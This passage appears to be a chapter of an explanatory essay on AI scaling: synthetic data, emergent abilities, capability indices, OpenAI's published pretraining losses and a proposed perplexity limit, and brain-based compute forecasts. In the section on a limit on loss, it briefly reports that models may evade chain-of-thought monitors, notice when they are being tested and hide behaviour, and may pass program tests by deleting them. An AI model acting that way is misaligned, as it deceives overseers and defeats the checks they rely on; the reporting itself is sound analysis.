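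*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Simple rewording was as useful as having 1.48 times as much web text, and adding explanations to make longer documents was as useful as having 1.80 times as much. In both studies, a language model that had learned from other text did the writing, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge outside the small collection, despite Yu and Xiong's efforts to prevent this.

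For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to compare mixtures of training text. Reworded pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages. In long training runs, a mixture of one-third reworded and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. The ordinary text was unfiltered, so rewording may have partly served as a filter, and the gain over a filtered collection like FineWeb could be much smaller. Models trained only on newly invented textbooks did clearly worse than those trained on the web. This fits the concern about *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' writing lose the rarer parts of human language. Training on reworded text did not show this effect, but the experiment covered only one round of writing and training.

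*It's All Training* (2026) reports more promising results for machine-written text. A model with 600 million parameters trained entirely on such text could answer questions without further training. The same model trained on web pages gave no valid answers until it was trained further, and even then it did much worse. Kang and colleagues instead measured how well models predict ordinary text, and text written as questions and answers naturally prepares a model to answer questions. Machine-written text also still depends on what people wrote, and the paper recommends starting from Wikipedia rather than crawled pages to produce it.

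### What the size of the web predicted

The amount of text on the web limits how much a model can learn from it. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText is enough for a model with 450 million parameters and FineWeb for one with 750 billion. The data term of the corrected 2022 scaling law, which estimates the loss from limited text, is 0.48 for OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens, 0.03 for FineWeb's 15 trillion and 0.01 for 300 trillion. These estimates leave out the differences in quality that Patel and Han measured.

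The web's size did not predict when a capable model would appear. Google's first index, in 1998, had 26 million pages, three times as many as WebText. At 1,200 tokens per page, the average document length in Li and colleagues' pool, the index would have held about 31 billion tokens before filtering, enough for a model the size of GPT-2. Kelly's 2005 figure of 600 billion pages was 75,000 times as many as WebText had, but no model had yet learned to write from them. That required a network trained to predict the next token, enough compute to train it, and a way to choose the pages.

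## Prediction loss as a measure of capability

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next token, but people use models to fix programs, answer questions and prove theorems. To forecast performance on these tasks, we also need to know how it depends on loss.

Loss and accuracy can disagree even on questions with only two possible answers. Suppose one model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51. It picks the right answer every time, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions out of ten and 0.3 on the other two. It gets only 80% right, but its loss is lower, at 0.28, because it gives such high probabilities to the eight answers it gets right. Real models seldom differ in this way, and within one family a lower loss usually goes with better scores, though the scores may not rise as smoothly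 as the loss falls.

### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities *emergent* because they could not be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

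This looked like the kind of threshold Peter Russell had expected in networks of people, but it came at a different size in each family of models. It also worried people who wanted to predict what a model could do before training it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others:

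| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

When a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, scores stay near zero and then rise steeply as models get larger, but the same models improve steadily on a test that counts correct digits. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Schaeffer and his co-authors found on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by scoring them more harshly. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some tasks fell steadily while the scores stayed near zero.

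However, someone who needs a correct sum gets little from a model that averages four digits right out of five, so for that person the jump in accuracy is real. Finer scoring helps to predict when the jump will come. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used a measure that rises gradually to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

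Finer scoring does not remove every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the test scores and losses of models of several sizes trained on the same text. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, which makes loss a better guide to performance than parameter count. But on MMLU and school mathematics problems, the models stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, even on gradual measures. This threshold applies only to the text and vocabulary used in the study. Researchers can predict many abilities from smaller models once they find a suitable measure, but they have no general way to predict the loss at which an untested ability will appear.

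### A single scale for many tests

Individual tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests on one scale, using the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so Epoch can add harder tests as old ones become too easy. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

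The original GPT-4 scores 126 on the index, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 152. The uncertainty is large for some models. The first version of GPT-4o, for example, scores 128.3, with a range from 117.9 to 130.6. A point also has no natural meaning, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150. A straight line on this scale therefore doesn't show that intelligence grows steadily.

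Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the longest tasks that models can usually complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

### OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 to 2026

Companies have rarely published the loss of their leading models, so outsiders could not compare loss with these scores. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The figures are for *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the loss of all 13 on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training data.

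overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The third column assumes natural logarithms:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

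These losses are lower than the 1.97 that the corrected formula predicts for Chinchilla, partly because code is more predictable than web text. After the opening bracket of a familiar command, for example, there may be only one sensible continuation.

In the last column, GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics differ by less than half a token. Such a small difference can matter a great deal because most tokens in a program are easy, and all good models predict them. The improvement is mostly in the difficult tokens, where predicting the next line may require understanding what the program is meant to do.

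The size of the improvement also depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were zero. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki names this unknown as one of the difficulties with his measure.

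His forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is also vague. He wrote that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. The graph supports the claim that lower loss has gone with more ability, but a list of past abilities and their losses is weak evidence for a threshold at 0.70.

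### Seven times faster

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. In the first, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year. In the second, which begins in February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

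Progress during the older period was uneven. GPT-4's loss was already 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, about as much as the first line falls over its full span of nearly four years. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The one clear exception was the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's curve therefore drops early, stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls steeply, so the estimated acceleration depends on how one fits lines to it. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

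The most ordinary explanation is that several years of improvements reached OpenAI's models together, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders widely believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining in that time. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. The commenter estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months.

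The plateau fits this account well. The fall to 0.76 averages roughly 0.04 a year over the three and a half years or so since GPT-4, about a quarter of the recent rate. If the account is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki thinks the opposite may happen, because an avalanche of new pretraining methods could come as early as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI would contribute to those discoveries. Thirteen models are too few to settle which view is right, particularly since only the models from 2026 lie on the steep part.

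Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. This fits the explanation that much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up, though both companies may also share a smaller acceleration.

### Could the measurement have bent the curve?

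The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. For example, developers now train models with more emphasis on code, so a model could become better at predicting OpenAI's software without improving as much at anything else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested part of this concern with 19 models whose weights anyone can download. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The results agreed closely, and his conclusions hardly changed with the kind of text. This makes it less likely that code is a misleading choice in general, but OpenAI's newest models may still have gained more on code than the models Ivanov tested.

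OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Chance affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single result, because all the models are tested on the same text. But a small sample of one company's code can still be unrepresentative. If recent models helped write some of that code, later models might also predict it more easily because it resembles their training data.

A change of vocabulary could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced one of about 200,000. Tokens in a larger vocabulary are longer on average, so a text has fewer of them and each is harder to predict. This raises the loss per token even if the model understands the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the graph understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,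 which makes the plateau look too flat. The change doesn't explain the steep fall, which came about two years later.

### GPT-4o and o3

During the plateau, OpenAI's models improved greatly at most tasks. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later. The table gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's own capability index, both as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), next to Epoch's scores:

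| Model | Loss of the base model | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The two indices agree well, even though different organisations calculated them. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss is only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower. Even if the lower loss produced all 10 points, a reduction of 0.002 would add less than one point at the same rate. Nearly all of o3's advantage must therefore come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

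Much of it came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. To multiply 37 by 46, a model without a chain of thought has to produce 1,702 at once. A reasoning model can first write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 6 is 222, then add them. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose useful steps, check them and try another approach when one fails.

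The base model's loss cannot reflect any of this, because OpenAI measures that loss before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity. The model has to predict each token of an existing text directly, without reasoning first.

The 22 points are harder to divide between reinforcement learning itself and giving the model longer to think. In a separate analysis of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, the computation spent on each answer and the use of written reasoning within the same few months. These changes also depend on one another, because a model that drifts off topic gains little from extra time, and training it to plan a long solution helps little if it must answer at once.

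One of Epoch's four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits. The gains from reinforcement learning may therefore have been smaller on tasks unlike the ones developers trained models on, a difference that would not show up in a single capability score.

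Anthropic's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's. According to oaoage, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index.

### Why the two measures bend at different times

The prediction loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025, while capability scores were rising quickly. The loss began falling steeply in 2026, but according to METR, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching change in trend at that time. If lower loss makes models more capable, the steep fall should have made the scores rise faster.

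METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Both indices let models use many tokens, so either kind of progress can raise the scores. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and more through better prediction afterwards. In a made-up example, a line of models gains 14 points from better use of tokens and one from lower loss in one year, then six and nine in the next. The index would rise by 15 points each year, even though the loss curve would bend.

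METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It would be fairly easy to test. If it is right, scores for models limited to the same small number of output tokens should have risen slowly during the plateau and faster in 2026. The hypothesis also depends on a coincidence, because improvement in the use of tokens must have slowed by about as much as improvement in prediction sped up. Alternatively, the index may be too coarse to show a recent change, because some of its error ranges are wide.

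Timing also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's best scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Some people attributed this second break to AI agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. However, the Sonnet figures show Anthropic's models already improving without lower loss between June 2024 and February 2025, so reinforcement learning probably helped before the break, if on a smaller scale.

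Ivanov estimated the effect across many developers. He predicted the scores of 19 models on Epoch's index from their release dates and their base models' losses, adjusted for differences in vocabulary. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so they would have kept 52% of that pace even if the loss had stopped improving.

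GPT-4o and o3 were less than a year apart and differed by far more than 6.9 points. This is not surprising, because Ivanov's estimate covers improvements across 19 models that all used reasoning already, while o3's lead over GPT-4o also includes the gain from introducing reasoning.

### A limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose a safety measure. He wants companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

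Loss has a clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit because it reflects improvements in training methods. If a company finds a method that needs half the compute, its models can improve while staying under a compute limit, but the improvement will show up in their loss. For this reason, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone.

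Companies would need to agree on how to measure prediction loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total error of 900. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing the total error by the number of characters solves this, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be difficult. The companies would still have to agree on a text. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

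Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One limitation is that loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives an example. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

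Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. Ivanov and Larsen and colleagues both give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable. A less obvious trick would be to give 1% of tokens a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5. This would raise the loss by about 0.085, slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later training might easily repair the flaw. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. That may be true of accidental distortion, but to catch a company that wants to cheat, a limit based on loss would need inspectors who can examine how the company trained the model.

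Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed environment might reward a model for making a program's tests pass even if the model does so by deleting them. A company that could no longer improve its base models would have more reason to build reinforcement learning environments quickly.

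If Ivanov's results also apply to the leading closed models, holding loss constant under the limit would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. He warns that they may not, and progress after pretraining could speed up once companies moved their researchers and computers to it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and might then make a large jump as soon as it ended. He would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models.

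Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of a limit on loss, in which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI down, and that a limit on loss could be part of a better arrangement.

Kaplan likewise wants to keep loss as one measure among several. He would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to the danger Pachocki has in mind than any average error on code, but it is harder to measure because a model that is good at hiding its behaviour may also hide it during the test.

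## Forecasts that turn brain size into computing power

A language model's loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, but no point on that curve corresponds to human intelligence. To put a date on human-level AI, forecasters need another target, and since the 1970s several have taken it from the brain. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, then extend the trend in hardware to predict when that much computing power will be affordable.

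### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a piece of nerve tissue whose job seemed fairly simple. The retina, at the back of the eye, sends its signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such report, so matching the retina would take

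1 million fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

This last multiplication is the weakest step. The same article lists 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that he scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10¹³. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, but a larger neuron does not necessarily do more computation.

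The figure for the retina is also doubtful. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith studied such estimates for the research funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, points out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

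Moravec supported his estimate with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to the game, but nobody had measured that share, and 1/3 or 1/300 would have been just as easy to accept.

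### Neurons, connections and firing rates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. His calculation in *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) was

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The rate of 200 a second is the least certain of the three numbers. Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, which would lower Kurzweil's total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. But one signal may need more than one calculation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to a later book, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for a detailed simulation and got 10¹⁹. He based his forecasts on about 10¹⁶, now arguing that this was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

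Kurzweil thought such differences hardly mattered. He expected the computing power that $1,000 buys to double about once a year, so even a thousandfold error would shift the date by only ten years. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra later assumed, the same error would shift the date by 25 years.

| Forecast | Predicted date | What arrived |
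|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | By about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ in a home computer costing about $1,000 | Before 2030 | A $10,000 graphics chip by 2020 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | By 2010 | About 2012 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | Around 2020 or 2023, in different passages | About 10¹³ for $1,000 in 2020 |

The figure for Blue Gene/L comes from The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), and those for 2020 come from Carlsmith. The comparison is rough because an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP are different units. Moravec's hardware dates were more accurate than Kurzweil's, largely because Moravec's target was 200 times lower. For $1,000 to buy Kurzweil's target level of computing power in 2023, the price of computing would have had to fall by a factor of about 2,000 between 2020 and 2023.

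Blue Gene/L did not become intelligent when it reached Moravec's figure, and Moravec had not expected it to. He thought nobody would devote a supercomputer to imitating one person, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, long after cheap hardware arrived. Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he favoured copying the brain's design from detailed scans. He also predicted that computers would be able to read and understand text by the 2010s. Language models came fairly close to that by then, but they learned from text, not brain scans.

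### How much would be enough?

Carlsmith asked a narrower question, which was how many operations a second would be enough to do anything a brain can do, given the right software. A computer might need far fewer if it had a better method. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate:

| Starting point | Calculation | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 signals a second, at 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, plus a similar amount for the neurons themselves | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
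| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for the retina, multiplied by 1,000 to a million | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image recognition | Computation used by a network, scaled up from part of the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | Signals per second, multiplied by the 500 to 600 FLOP that supercomputers perform for each comparable transfer | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | The most that an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ |

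The image-recognition estimate uses a network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to match their speed. Carlsmith assumed in his middle case that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain, but he calls his assumptions "very made-up".

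The energy figure comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computers erase bits with every operation, so a 20-watt computer can perform only a limited number of operations per second. Carlsmith does not treat the result as a strict upper limit, because the brain may compute in ways that erase fewer bits.

Carlsmith put most weight on signals between neurons. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's work, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The weakest step is deciding how much of a neuron's inner working matters. One elaborate model of a single neuron implies about 10²¹ for the brain, a million times his central figure. Carlsmith had no working copy of a brain to check his choice against, and neither did Goertzel, who gave very different totals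 for accurate and simplified neurons in the 1990s.

He gave no date for human-level AI. By his central estimate, ten graphics chips costing about $100,000 could already perform enough operations in 2020, but they might lack the necessary memory or communication speed, and the software did not yet exist.

### From running speed to training compute

Developers create neural networks by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

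Moravec also suggested that factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, would train programs that could then be copied into every robot. If the robot's computer ran at his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, four months of training on the factory computer would take about 10²⁴ operations, close to what some of the largest language models of 2022 used in training. But his predicted dates were only for the robot's computer.

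Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, centred her forecast on training compute. She announced it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were still changing. She defined a *transformative* model as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, then when a developer could afford to do so.

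For the first estimate she used six *biological anchors*, which are different ways of deriving an amount of training compute from biology. Epoch AI summarises them and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model that runs at the brain's speed gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
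| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

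The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

Scaling laws enter through the neural-network and genome anchors, because they give the amount of data that a model of a certain size needs. The short-horizon figure can be roughly reproduced with the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter, although that rule is newer than Cotra's report:

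1. Her estimate for the finished program was about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, according to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page based on Scott Alexander's blog. The seconds are "subjective", which means that in each one the model processes as much as a person does in a second. For reading, that is three or four words, or about five tokens.
2. A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, or ten per parameter in a subjective second. A model that performs 10¹⁶ operations in that time therefore has 10¹⁵ parameters.
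3. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens of training data.
4. Training takes 6 × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁶, or about 10³² FLOP.

This model would have nearly 6,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the calculation extends the scaling laws far beyond the models researchers had tested in 2020.

The *horizon* is how long a model must work before it is clear whether a change to it was an improvement. A model that predicts text can learn from each token, but a model that learns to run a company may have to work for months before anyone can tell whether a decision was good, so each example takes months of computation. Cotra regarded the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and the three neural-network anchors cover horizons from one second to 32 years.

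### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a brain performs

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

By the usual formula, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, almost a third of a lifetime of brain computation. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM, from 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two and a half lifetimes. The 32B model in the K2-Horizon family took about four. If Carlsmith's wider range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is right, a lifetime could be 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the low end, GPT-3's training would have used 30 lifetimes.

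PaLM could not do everything an adult can, so matching a lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. Cotra had expected this. According to Epoch AI, she calculated about 10²⁷ FLOP from the brain figures, a thousand times a lifetime of computation, then raised the median to 10²⁸. One reason was that human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another was that the lower figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game *StarCraft*, had used enough compute for transformative AI, even though AlphaStar was clearly not transformative.

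Someone who read four words a second without a break for 32 years would read about 4 billion words, or 6 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 50 times as many, with less total computation than the person's brain would perform in those years. By this estimate, a brain performs much more computation than GPT-3 for each word it takes in. Nobody knows how much of the brain's greater efficiency in learning comes from this extra computation.

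### From an amount of compute to a date

To turn FLOP into years, Cotra combined three trends. These are her approximate assumptions for the period after 2025:

| Trend | Assumption | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | The compute needed halves every two to three years | 1.32 times |
| Price of computation | Halves every two and a half years | 1.32 times |
| Spending on one training run | Doubles every two years | 1.41 times |
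| All three together | | 2.46 times |

She also assumed that spending could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's yearly output and that the fall in prices would level off after a millionfold improvement.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends lead to a date. Its median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times what GPT-3 used. At 2.46 times a year, that much growth takes log(10¹¹) / log(2.46), or 28 years, so counting from 2020 gives 2048. Cotra's full model, with all the anchors and limits, gave a similar answer. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls a median of about 2050 and a probability of about 15% by 2036.

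Later forecasters mostly kept this method and changed the inputs. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements for the years since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective compute*, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the methods, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the measured factor was 10.7. The expected 3.6 is higher than the 2.46 above, probably because Cotra expected faster growth before 2025.

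Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which had tripled each year instead of rising by about 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not yet test their methods on one directly. But even the 16-month figure implies that efficiency rose only 1.7-fold a year. She had written that she had done "very little research" on this input, and nostalgebraist called it a weakness at the time.

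With growth of 10.7 times a year, the medium-horizon calculation takes less than 11 years and ends around 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Alexander concludes that one wrong parameter was enough to ruin an otherwise very good forecast. He seems right about the model's sensitivity, but that doesn't show that the corrected forecast is accurate. He notes that 2030 matches what people now expect, but they could be wrong. The efficiency figure is also uncertain, since Ho and colleagues' estimate has a wide range.

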